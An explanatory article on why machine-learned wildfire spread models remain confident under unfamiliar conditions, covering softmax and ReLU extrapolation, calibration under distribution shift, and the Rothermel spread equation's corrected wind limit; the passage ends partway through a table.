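# Why machine-learned fire models stay confident in unfamiliar conditions, and how an interface could warn the operator

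## How fires are forecast, and what "outside the training conditions" means

A wildfire spread forecast estimates where a fire will go, how fast it will get there and how intensely it will burn, usually over the next few hours or days. Fire agencies have long made such forecasts with equations. More recently, researchers have built machine-learning models that contain no prescribed fire equations and instead learn the relation between conditions and spread from records of past fires or from the output of an older simulator. These learned models return an answer for any input in the right format. If the wind is twice as strong as any in its training data, a learned model still produces a map, which may look much like the map for any other day. This is a problem for the operator, the person who acts on the forecast, such as a fire behaviour analyst, an incident commander or someone deciding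 whether to evacuate a valley.

### From a wind reading to an evacuation

Suppose a fire is burning in grass and timber above a town at ten in the morning. To forecast its spread that afternoon, an analyst needs its current perimeter, the slope of the ground, the wind, a map of the fuel (vegetation classed by how it burns), and the fuel's moisture, which depends on humidity and recent weather. Most of these inputs need preparation. For example, IFTDSS's *Landscape Fire Behavior Inputs*, the input list for a US government planning tool, defines wind speed at 20 feet above the vegetation, but the spread equations use the wind at about flame height, so someone has to convert it.

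McAllister's *The wildfire problem* (2026), a survey of the field by a US Forest Service fire scientist, shows how much the analyst decides by judgement. The nearest weather station may not reflect the wind on the fireline, and the fuel map may predate last year's fire. US models would badly overpredict a day's growth if they ran for all 24 hours, so the analyst enters a "burn period", a best guess at how long the fire will stay active. When recent forecasts have been wrong, the analyst adjusts the inputs until the model reproduces what the fire did.

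The model then computes the fire's spread and maps it, typically as a perimeter for each coming hour. The analyst interprets the map and, according to the US National Wildfire Coordinating Group's job description, *Fire Behavior Analyst*, presents the forecast at planning and operational briefings. The forecast then reaches the people who place crews and advise on evacuations.

Some forecasting tools give faster results by automating more of the work. NWCG's *WFDSS Automated Basic Fire Behavior* describes a tool that asks the user for little more than an area, a date and a time, fetches the forecast wind itself and returns results within a minute or so. According to National Weather Service guidance, dispatchers can run it. The instructions warn that more automation leaves the user less able to refine the inputs. It also removes a step at which an experienced person might have noticed something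 odd. CSIRO's *Everyday AI workplace productivity* reports that an officer in Australia can enter a fire's location into the simulator Spark and have a public warning out in about ten minutes, whereas a paper prediction took about an hour. In New South Wales, analysts assess each computed prediction, decide whether to endorse it, and can enter one of their own, according to HeliOps' *Goddess of Strategy*. *Fire prediction simulators*, from the Australasian council of fire agencies (AFAC), reports that many experts still do not trust current models for critical operations without thorough manual validation.

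### Three kinds of model

Most operational forecasts use empirical or semi-empirical equations for fire spread. The US system uses Rothermel's equation, an energy balance whose coefficients come from laboratory burns of shredded wood and stacked sticks. The Canadian and Australian systems rely more on fitting curves to data from field experiments and wildfires. The Canadian system draws on more than 300 fires and, according to McAllister, has had no meaningful update since 1992. All three systems calculate the speed of the fire's leading edge, then use an ellipse to estimate spread at the flanks and rear. They run fast enough for an analyst to repeat a forecast thousands of times with slightly different weather.

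Fluid-dynamics simulations start from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in the moving air. Coupled fire-atmosphere simulations link a fire model to a weather model, so that heat from the fire changes the wind, which in turn drives the fire. These simulations can reproduce behaviour that the operational equations leave out, such as fire-induced winds. But no single simulation spans both combustion, which happens over fractions of a millimetre, and a smoke plume, which extends over kilometres. Coupled models such as WRF-Fire therefore use Rothermel's equation for the fire itself. Most of this work is still at the research stage. In the broad sense, "physics-based" covers both these simulations and the spread equations, since both rest on stated equations for heat and spread.

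Learned fire models are trained on examples of past fires. For *DailyWildfireCAN*, Ettahri, Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,440 Canadian fires from 2017 to 2024, each larger than 500 hectares. Each example is a square of land about 23 kilometres across, divided into 90-metre pixels, with 33 layers of input covering terrain, weather, vegetation, satellite images and the area already burned. The target is the set of pixels that newly burned between day *t* and day *t* + 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, without modelling heat transfer, until its score for each pixel tends to match what happened.

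A surrogate is a learned model that imitates a simulator, so it also reproduces the simulator's errors. Radi Abdelwahed, Olutayo and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Wildfire Hazard Mapping Across Canada with an AI Surrogate Modelling Framework*, trained one on BurnP3+, a Canadian system that repeatedly simulates whole fire seasons. Their data came from about 22 million simulated fires, with weather from 1980 to 2024. For one region, the surrogate took about three minutes on four processor cores, compared with 38.9 hours on 32 cores for the simulator. The surrogate estimates long-run hazard for planning and does not forecast the position of a live fire.

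### Where agencies use AI now

Fire agencies use AI mainly to find fires and sort data. KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) reports that California's camera network detected 915 fires in 2025 before any member of the public reported them. People check the alerts, and the company Pano AI, whose software once mistook a snow blower for smoke, has a person review every one. In Falconer's *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (2026), Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service says that AI also helps separate real signals from noise in satellite data. FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026) reports that Cal Fire, California's fire agency, has turned to AI to map buildings and evacuation routes for planning.

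Spread forecasting is much less advanced than smoke detection. Mother Jones' *The future of wildfire response* (2026) states that fire managers do not yet have an AI system they can rely on to predict a wildfire's movement accurately, and quotes a firefighter turned researcher who says that most incident commanders work from experience. The gap also has a practical cause beyond the state of the models, which is that an analyst who doubts a smoke alert can look at the camera image but can't check tomorrow's predicted perimeter until tomorrow.

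An operator cannot tell from the label "AI" which kind of model is running. CSIRO, the Australian science agency, calls Spark "AI-powered", though AFAC describes it as a framework that runs existing fire behaviour models. Learned models can also supply a forecast's inputs. AFAC's *Bushfire Emerging Technologies Hub* describes a project that combines field observations with satellite data to map how far grass has dried, and Spark can use the map. An error in a learned model could then affect a forecast that otherwise comes from equations.

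### What counts as outside

The training distribution is the range and combinations of conditions in the data a model learned from. Write *x* for the inputs and *y* for the outcome, here whether a pixel burns. The training data reflect a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often different conditions occur, and P(y | x) describes how fire behaves under them. Distribution shift means that at least one of these distributions differs between training and use. An out-of-distribution input is one that is very unlikely under the training P(x).

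The easiest case to picture is a single input value outside the range of the training data. Before 2023, the largest area burned in one Canadian season was 6.7 million hectares, in 1989. Ettahri and colleagues report that about 15 million hectares burned in 2023. A hypothetical model built in 2022 might have used the season's burned area so far as a rough sign of how stretched the crews were. By the end of the 2023 season, that input would have been more than twice its previous maximum. Comparing it with the minimum and maximum in the training data would have caught the problem.

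The same comparison misses an unseen combination of ordinary values. Radi Abdelwahed and colleagues created such a combination by pairing the forest and terrain of central Québec with the weather of southern British Columbia. This raised the mean Fire Weather Index, Canada's summary score for fuel dryness and wind, from 19.3 to 29.1. Both the landscape and the weather are real, but the training data did not include this pairing. The surrogate's average burn probability for the region roughly tripled. The researchers expected an increase, but they did not run BurnP3+ on the same inputs, so the study does not show whether a tripling is about right.

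The relation between inputs and outcome can change even when the inputs look normal. McAllister classes the Lahaina fire of 2023 and the Palisades and Eaton fires of 2025 as largely urban fires that happened to start in vegetation. Once houses ignite other houses, the fuel differs from the fuel in the training data. Wind, humidity and slope may all be familiar while P(y | x) is different, and checking the inputs won't reveal the change unless they describe the buildings. Firefighting can cause a similar change that is harder to see. Recorded perimeters show where fires stopped with crews working on them, but when many fires burn at once and crews run short, the same wind and fuel can produce a larger fire.

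Whether an input looks unfamiliar also depends on whether one compares the raw inputs or a network's internal representations of them. *From Next Day Wildfire to Next Days Wildfire* (2026) compares two collections of fires, WSTS+ and AFSeq. In the raw inputs, 34% of the AFSeq samples differed from everything in WSTS+. In the internal representations of a network trained only on WSTS+, just 5% did, because most of the new fires were represented similarly to those in the training data.

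### Why the worst fires are rare in the data

US crews put out 98% of wildland fires before they pass 100 hectares. *Why only a few wildfires become extreme* (Hosansky, 2026), which reports on a paper by the atmospheric scientist Janice Coen, says the few percent that grow fast and keep spreading account for nearly all the area burned. In Coen's account, an extreme fire needs vegetation ready to burn, a short-lived weather pattern that supports rapid spread, and an ignition in the wrong place during that weather. Each happens fairly often, but all three coincide much less often. About 73% of warm years since 1983 brought no exceptional burned area to the contiguous United States. A model's training data may therefore include each condition without including the combination.

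Datasets that leave out small fires, such as DailyWildfireCAN, don't solve this, because large fires also burn moderately most of the time. A model trained on every day of a large fire therefore learns mostly from moderate days. The August Complex of 2020, California's largest fire on modern record, burned nearly 418,000 hectares, but surveys found high soil burn severity in only 8% of its northern zone and 4% of its southern zone.

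Fire models have little data to train on. McAllister estimates that a learned spread model would need at least tens of thousands of fire perimeters, and perhaps millions, with matching fuel and weather data. WildfireSpreadTS, a widely used US collection, holds 607 fires. The satellites that supply most daily perimeters pass once or twice a day and need fairly clear skies, so a two-hour run downhill appears only as the difference between two maps. The winds that drive such a run can last minutes and span hundreds of yards, too brief and local for most forecast systems to resolve. As a result, even an extreme fire in the training data may have ordinary weather recorded with it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has warned in testimony that scarce data on rare events may limit AI's usefulness for forecasting extreme wildfires.

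### What "confident" means

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, such as 95% that a pixel will burn. A numerical forecast is more confident when its range is narrower, so 18 to 22 metres a minute is a more confident forecast than 5 to 40. Neither measure shows whether the forecast is right. To assess that, we check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the pixels it gives an 80% chance of burning will burn.

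Calibration is measured over a particular set of cases, and the average can hide large errors on rare ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 pixels a 5% chance of burning. Of these, 9,900 come from ordinary days, and 450 of them burn. The other 100 come from extreme days, and 50 of them burn. In total, 500 pixels burn, which is exactly 5%, so the forecasts are calibrated overall even though pixels on extreme days burn at ten times the predicted rate.

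Common scores would not expose the problem either. Ettahri and colleagues compare models by precision (the share of predicted pixels that burned), recall (the share of burned pixels that the model predicted) and the area under the curve that relates the two. That area depends only on how the model ranks pixels, so halving every probability would not change it.

Many fire models give no measure of confidence. Rothermel's equation yields one rate of spread, and a simulator that uses it draws one predicted fire edge on the map for three o'clock. Nothing in that output implies certainty, but a reader with ten minutes to issue a warning may well take it as certain. Running the simulator many times with varied weather gives a range of results that reflects uncertainty about the weather. An error in the spread equation affects every run, so it does not widen the range. Even a map of probabilities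 can lack a measure of its own uncertainty. BurnP3+ computes burn probability by counting how often a cell burns across simulated seasons, and a surrogate that returns 0.02 for that cell is estimating the result of that count without indicating how far off it might be. People who call a fire model confident may mean that it assigned a high probability to its answer, or only that it gave a number without any measure of uncertainty.

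## Why a learned model can become more confident as inputs become less familiar

A classifier calculates its confidence in the same way whether the weather is ordinary or a windstorm is stronger than any in its training data. No step in the calculation measures how far the input is from that data. In one common type of neural network, the stated probability can rise towards 100% as conditions become less familiar. It is less clear how often real fire models do this, because their inputs have limits and other tendencies can lower confidence.

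### From inputs to a probability

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants known as biases, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this over several layers. The last layer returns one number, a score or logit, for each possible answer. Scores can take any value, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

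Here f_k(x) is the score of answer *k* for the input *x*, and the sum runs over all the answers. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 101. Softmax also makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a network whose only answers are "fire spreads" and "fire does not spread" divides the full 100% between those two, even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

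Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i)

The sum runs over the *N* training examples and penalises a low probability for what actually happened. An input that resembles none of the examples adds no term to the sum, so training does not directly constrain the answer there. The network still returns an answer, using weights fitted to other inputs. The loss also keeps falling after the network gets an example right. With two possible answers, the loss is 0.13 when the gap in favour of the correct one is 2, and 0.02 when the gap is 4. Training therefore tends to widen the gaps, which raises confidence.

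### A wind beyond the record

Take an invented model with a single input, the wind speed *u* in metres a second. It fixes the score for "fire does not spread" at 0 and computes the score for "fire spreads" as

s(u) = −1.2 + 0.2u − 0.4 · max(0, u − 8)

The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many networks use it as their non-linear step. Below 8 m/s the last term is zero, so the score rises with the wind. Above 8 m/s the formula simplifies to 2 − 0.2u, and the score falls. It falls because the windiest days in the training data, with winds up to 18 m/s, were also wet, and fires barely moved.

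| Wind (m/s) | Score for "fire spreads" | Probability of spread | Confidence in the top answer | Probability of spread with the score halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 25 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 40 | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 0.047 |

At a wind speed of 15 m/s, which is within the record, the model predicts a probability of spread somewhat below one half. On a dry day at 40 m/s, which is outside the record, the predicted probability is close to zero, because the model extends the line it fitted to wet, windy days.

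Adding fuel moisture as a second input might not help. Every very windy day in the data was also wet, so the model could attribute the slow fires to the wind, the moisture or both, and fit the data equally well. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that an idealised two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear relation everywhere if the training data extend in every direction of the input space. Some directions are missing when two features always occur together, as in the paper's example of a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

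### The theorem behind the example

The wind model is a simple example of a general result. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. For any input, each unit is either off (it returns zero) or on (it passes its value along). As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own *V* and *a*. The wind model has two, which meet at 8 m/s. The outermost regions extend to infinity.

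Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many, the path must eventually enter a region and stay there. In that last region, the score of answer *k* is

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k is the row of *V* that belongs to answer *k*. Every score is now a straight line in α. The line with the steepest upward slope overtakes the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. If g_j is the amount by which its slope exceeds that of answer *j*, and c_j is the difference in their constants, the leading answer has probability

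1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(c_j − α·g_j))

with the sum over the other answers. Each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem applies only if inputs can grow without limit and no region's *V* contains two identical rows. If two answers had the same row, the gap between their scores would stay constant within that region. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on rows a very weak one that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The result holds for almost every direction, because two answers could tie for the steepest slope in a few exceptional ones. It covers simple, convolutional and residual networks that use ReLU or leaky ReLU.

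The theorem does not determine which answer the model becomes confident in. If the windy training days had been dry, the wind model's outer slope might have been positive, and the model would have been nearly certain, and correct, that fire spreads in a 40 m/s wind. An operator can learn little from high confidence far from the training data about whether a prediction is right, because that confidence comes from the outer slope whether or not the slope matches how fire behaves.

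### Rescaling the scores and declining to answer

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides every score by a constant *T* before softmax. Engineers choose *T* on held-out data so that the probabilities better match the outcomes. In the wind model, *T* = 2 halves the score and raises the probability of spread at 40 m/s from 0.0025 to 0.047, so the model is still 95% confident in the wrong answer. With a larger *T*, confidence rises more slowly as wind speed increases, but it still rises. Bringing the forecast at 40 m/s back to 0.27 would require *T* = 6, which would also move the forecast at 15 m/s from 0.27 to 0.46 and make it less accurate in conditions familiar from training.

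A reject option, which makes the model decline to answer when its confidence is low, fails for the same reason. If the model refers every case below 90% confidence to an analyst, it refers winds of 8 and 15 m/s, which are within the range of its training data, but answers on its own at 25 and 40 m/s, outside that range.

Hein and colleagues show that some classifiers behave differently. A radial-basis-function network builds each score from bumps centred on the training examples:

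f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each bump fades with distance from its example *x_l*, at a rate set by γ. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, and softmax gives each of *K* answers a probability near 1/K. The confident extrapolation therefore comes from the ReLU network's straight lines, and softmax alone does not produce it. But on a fire map with two possible answers, near-equal probabilities would appear as a chance of spread near 50%, which would need explaining because an operator could easily mistake it for a forecast based on evidence.

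### Real inputs have limits

Wind, humidity and slope all have physical limits, so no fire model receives the infinitely large inputs that the theorem describes. The wind model still reached 99.75% confidence at a wind speed a little over twice the highest in its record.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. Multiplying can push pixels outside the valid range, so the researchers also clipped them back into it. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. Keeping inputs within the valid range therefore doesn't rule out high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, though these images came from a deliberate search for it.

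Without such a search, confidence was usually lower on unfamiliar images, but often still too high. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 95% confidence on new images of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers, where all ten of its possible answers were wrong.

The way software prepares the inputs also affects the model's confidence. Software commonly standardises each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which changes the units but doesn't limit how extreme the input can be. With a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 3, a wind of 40 m/s enters the network as 11.3. If the software clipped the input by replacing every wind above 18 m/s with 18, the wind model would give a 17% chance of spread in any stronger wind. That is less confident than 0.25%, but the model would then treat a record windstorm as the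 windiest wet day in its data.

### When forecasts continue, flatten or return to the average

Many fire models forecast a quantity, such as a rate of spread, and use no softmax. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line accounted for more than 99% of their variation. The networks could extend a linear relation correctly but failed on quadratic and square-root ones.

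Other networks' outputs level off beyond the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) fitted three toy curves using networks with and without layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values for each input to a standard mean and spread. Plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

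Predictions can also drift back towards an average. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and compared their outputs on shifted data with the constant answer that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, this constant is the average training outcome, and for a classifier it is how often each answer occurred in training. The more easily a separate model could distinguish the shifted data from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the constant.

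Kang and colleagues trace this to how signals pass through the network's layers. A trained network's weights respond most strongly to a narrow set of patterns common in the training data. These patterns tend to be weaker in an unfamiliar input, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases account for most of the output. They found that the output of the biases alone was close to the best constant prediction.

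An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a fire's true rate of spread, in metres a minute, is 0.1u², and the training winds are spread evenly between 0 and 18 m/s. At 40 m/s the true rate is 160. A network that continues the line at the edge of its data forecasts 112, one that flattens there forecasts 32, and one that returns to its training average forecasts 11. All three are too low, and a single number does not show the operator which has occurred. (Flattening is also one candidate explanation for the apparent cap on learned models' forecasts of record weather.)

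The return towards the constant that Kang and colleagues describe can lower a classifier's confidence, whereas under Hein's theorem confidence rises. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. Hein and colleagues make an input larger and larger. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern, using rotated digits, blurred faces and objects redrawn as sketches, and their mathematical analysis limits the size of the inputs. An extreme fire day often has familiar features at unfamiliar strength, such as more wind and drier fuel, so it is closer to Hein's case. A new mix of terrain and vegetation may be closer to Kang's. Both comparisons are inferences from how the experiments work, since neither group used fire data.

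Returning to the constant doesn't guarantee caution either. It produces a cautious prediction when the answers are about equally common in training, because the constant then spreads the probability evenly, but burned pixels are usually a minority. If 3% of the training pixels burned, a fire classifier that falls back on its constant gives each pixel a 3% chance of burning. That is 97% confidence that the pixel won't burn, so the map would show low risk everywhere the classifier does this.

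A different training target can make the fallback safer. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action: +1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class gives an average reward of −3.5, so a network that falls back on predicting the average reward for each action will abstain. Their network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. A fire agency could in principle do the same with "refer to an analyst" as one of the actions, though it would have to assign a numerical penalty to a missed evacuation.

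### Shortcut features

A shortcut is a feature that correlated with the outcome in the training data without causing it, as strong wind did with slow fires in the invented model. Shortcuts help explain why unfamiliar inputs don't all have the same effect. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the predicted ages and moved them away from it. They suspect that the network used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Inside the network, the signal tended to shrink with blur and grow with speckle, which fits this explanation.

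The same could happen with satellite images of a fire. Haze might send the model's forecast back towards the average if it hides the patterns the model relies on, or push the forecast to an extreme if it resembles one of them. An analyst who knew only that the image was unusual could not tell which to expect.

### Networks that limit their confidence

The theorem does not apply to some modified networks. Ziomek and colleagues prove that adding a single layer normalisation to an infinitely wide network keeps its output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite limit for every possible input. Without it, some training sets lead to unlimited outputs. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, because other weights can fit the data equally well and still give outputs of any size.

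Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, make the corresponding point for classifiers. Layer normalisation bounds the gaps between scores, so the top probability has a limit below 1. Batch normalisation does not set such a limit, because it controls scores for the training set, not for inputs far from it. Even with layer normalisation, the limit can be high. If the wind model's score levelled off at −6, its confidence would stop rising at 99.75%.

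Rashid and colleagues add an extra answer that stands for "unfamiliar". Its score uses the squares of the network's internal features, with positive weights, while the ordinary scores use the features themselves. Squares grow faster, so the extra score eventually exceeds the others. In the wind model, an extra score of 0.01u² − 8 would give "unfamiliar" a probability of 0.002 at 15 m/s and 0.9997 at 40 m/s. The method also trains on examples from outside the task, to recognise unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data. For fire, someone would have to choose those examples.

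The choice of training examples matters. In an earlier attempt, Hein and colleagues trained networks to give uniform probabilities on random noise and on nearby noise images that drew the highest confidence. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the level for a uniform spread over ten answers. On photographs of house numbers, it fell from 80% to 26%. But on photographs of other kinds of objects, which look more like the training images, it stayed at 76%. An unfamiliar fire day may also look much like the days in the training data, so training on noise might not lower a fire model's confidence on such a day.

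### Calibration under shift since 2019

Early studies found widespread overconfidence. In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that the neural networks of the time gave confidence scores well above their accuracy. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration gets worse when inputs differ from the training data, even where accuracy partly holds up, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises. Later findings have been more mixed.

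Most of these studies use the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. A score of 0.7 means confidence and accuracy differ by 70 percentage points on average.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent types of image network with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. The recent networks were more accurate but underconfident on familiar images. On a newly collected test set, their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

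This improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new networks, but the new ones started out underconfident. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time and states 80% confidence. If a shift lowers both figures to 76%, the network looks perfectly calibrated. If someone had first corrected its confidence to 90%, the same shift might have left it stating 86% confidence and being right 76% of the time. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. Under the most severe image corruption, one recent network's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Their results also did not carry over to medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation. Fire data share some of the medical collections' distinguishing features, such as few examples and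 unbalanced outcomes, so good calibration on web photographs is weak evidence that a fire model will be well calibrated.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues report the most encouraging results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or photographs from new places. Networks adapted from foundation models, which are already trained on very large datasets, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles also helped. For single models, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images to the recalibration data. Gains under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data, which is awkward for an agency that judges a model mainly on ordinary days.

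Results are less favourable for satellite images, a common input to learned fire models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a simple classifier on top, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy on four classification datasets fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. Poor accuracy is unsurprising at the highest level, where cloud covers the whole image, but confidence did not fall with it, and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders.

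Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs, although the two groups had been equally well calibrated on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that satellite training may favour features that change little when the image degrades. Such features are useful under thin haze, but under heavy cloud the classifier still receives something close to its usual input and keeps its usual confidence. Several of these encoders are vision transformers, which Hein's theorem doesn't cover because they include layer normalisation, so a network outside the theorem can still be badly overconfident.

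Temperature scaling could not offset the loss of calibration under cloud. Ensembles couldn't either, perhaps because their five members shared the same features and differed only in the final classifier. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method with built-in uncertainty, roughly halved the expected calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The encoders' calibration rankings on clear and cloudy images were almost unrelated, so a fire agency could not use scores on clear images to choose the safer encoder for cloudy conditions.

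The problem also occurs with data other than images. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that recalibration methods for networks that work on linked data fail, as temperature scaling does, when the target data change.

Fire research has only begun to measure calibration. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026) describes existing deep-learning spread models as largely deterministic, meaning they give one answer with no estimate of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019 for an ensemble that forecasts the next day's fire danger. But that average is little guide to calibration on extreme days, which are too rare to check separately with any precision. If a model makes forecasts with 90% confidence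 on ten such days and gets eight right, that result is about as likely if its true accuracy is 65% as if it is 90%.

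## How physics-based fire models fail and how the cause can be found

The equations behind most operational fire forecasts can be read term by term, so when a forecast goes wrong, an analyst can often work out which number was wrong or which process the model leaves out. The weights in a trained network have no separate physical meaning, so nobody can check whether a particular weight suits dry grass in strong wind. Even with the equations, though, a bad forecast may look as plausible as a good one, and a flawed limit in the main US equation went uncorrected for four decades.

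### The Rothermel equation

Richard Rothermel, an engineer at the US Forest Service's fire laboratory in Missoula, published his equation for surface fire spread in 1972. Andrews (2018), in *The Rothermel Surface Fire Spread Model and Associated Developments*, gives it as

R = I_R · ξ · (1 + φ_w + φ_s) / (ρ_b · ε · Q_ig)

Here R is the speed of the fire's leading edge. The top line is the heat that reaches the unburned fuel, and the bottom line is the heat needed to ignite it.

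| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I_R | Reaction intensity | Rate at which each unit area of the fire front releases heat |
| ξ | Propagating flux ratio | Share of that heat that brings neighbouring fuel to ignition when there is no wind |
| φ_w | Wind factor | Extra heating of the fuel due to wind |
| φ_s | Slope factor | Extra heating of the fuel due to slope |
| ρ_b | Bulk density | Dry weight of fuel in a unit volume of the fuel bed |
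| ε | Effective heating number | Share of a fuel particle that has reached ignition temperature when flaming starts |
| Q_ig | Heat of preignition | Heat needed to ignite a unit weight of fuel |

The equation is semi-empirical. Its framework is the conservation of energy, which Rothermel's colleague William Frandsen had applied to a small volume of fuel ahead of a steady fire. Frandsen's version had no analytical solution, because nobody knew the mechanisms behind some of its heat flows. Rothermel supplied the missing terms from experiments. The wind factor, for example, is a fitted curve:

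φ_w = A · U^B

U is the wind speed at about flame height, known as the midflame wind. A and B both depend on how fine the fuel is, and A also depends on how tightly it is packed. B ranges from about 1 to 2. Rothermel fitted the curve to wind-tunnel burns and a set of Australian grassfires. Other parts of the model have less evidence behind them. For example, the weights that combine live and dead fuel of different sizes come from mathematical reasoning, not experiments. Frank Albini, who revised the equation in 1976, later credited the achievement partly to "bold extrapolation, and luck".

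Andrews also notes that the equation applies to a steady fire in uniform fuel within about six feet of the ground, with at least some fine dead fuel present. It does not cover fire in the tops of tall trees, smouldering, or fuel that keeps burning after the front has passed.

### How the equation came to have a wind limit

On 7 February 1967, 110 fires burned across southern Tasmania and killed 62 people in five and a half hours. The Australian researcher Alan McArthur reconstructed their spread. In his data, grassfires spread faster as the wind rose to about 45 km/h at 10 metres above the ground, but slowed as the wind rose further. He suggested that a very strong wind breaks a grassfire's front into narrow tongues, many of which go out.

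Rothermel fitted his wind factor only to the fires that sped up. To deal with the rest, he set a maximum wind speed for each fire, above which the predicted spread stays constant. Andrews, Cruz and Rothermel first published the full derivation in *Examination of the wind speed limit function* (2013).

It starts from the idea that a more intense fire can withstand a stronger wind. Laboratory work had linked the tilt of a flame to the ratio between the power of the wind and the power of the fire:

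q · U / (I_R · J)

In this ratio, q is the pressure of the moving air and J converts units of heat into units of work. Rothermel took the wind speed at which McArthur's fires stopped accelerating and multiplied it by 0.4 to get a midflame wind of about 1,000 feet a minute, or 18 km/h. Nobody had measured the Tasmanian fuel in detail, so he assumed values for it and calculated a reaction intensity of 1,105 Btu per square foot per minute. The ratio was then 0.000319, which corresponds to a flame tilted about 60 degrees from vertical. He treated that as the maximum tilt before the fire stopped speeding up.

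To extend the result to other fires, Rothermel let U vary but kept q at its value for 1,000 feet a minute. The ratio then rises in proportion to U, and it passes 0.000319 when

U > 0.9 · I_R

This was a mistake, which Rothermel himself found while working on the 2013 paper. Air pressure rises with the square of the wind speed, so the ratio rises with U³. The corrected limit is

U = 96.8 · I_R^(1/3)

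The two formulas agree at the intensity he had assumed for the Tasmanian grass. For weaker fires the corrected limit is higher, and for stronger ones it is much lower. In chaparral, a dense shrubland, the correction lowers the limit from 188 km/h to 40 km/h.

The effect is largest in sparse fuel. Andrews and colleagues calculated the spread of a fire in short, sparse grass, with 8% moisture in the dead grass, 100% in the live grass and a midflame wind of 20 km/h. The table adds to their results the wind factor, calculated from their values of A = 0.92 and B = 1.55, and the distance the fire covers in an hour.

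| Version of the equation | Wind speed used (km/h) | Wind factor | Spread (m/min) | Distance in an hour (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 2.6 | 4 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Corrected limit | 9.6 | 31 | 1.3 | 78 |
| No limit | 20 | 96 | 4.1 | 246 |

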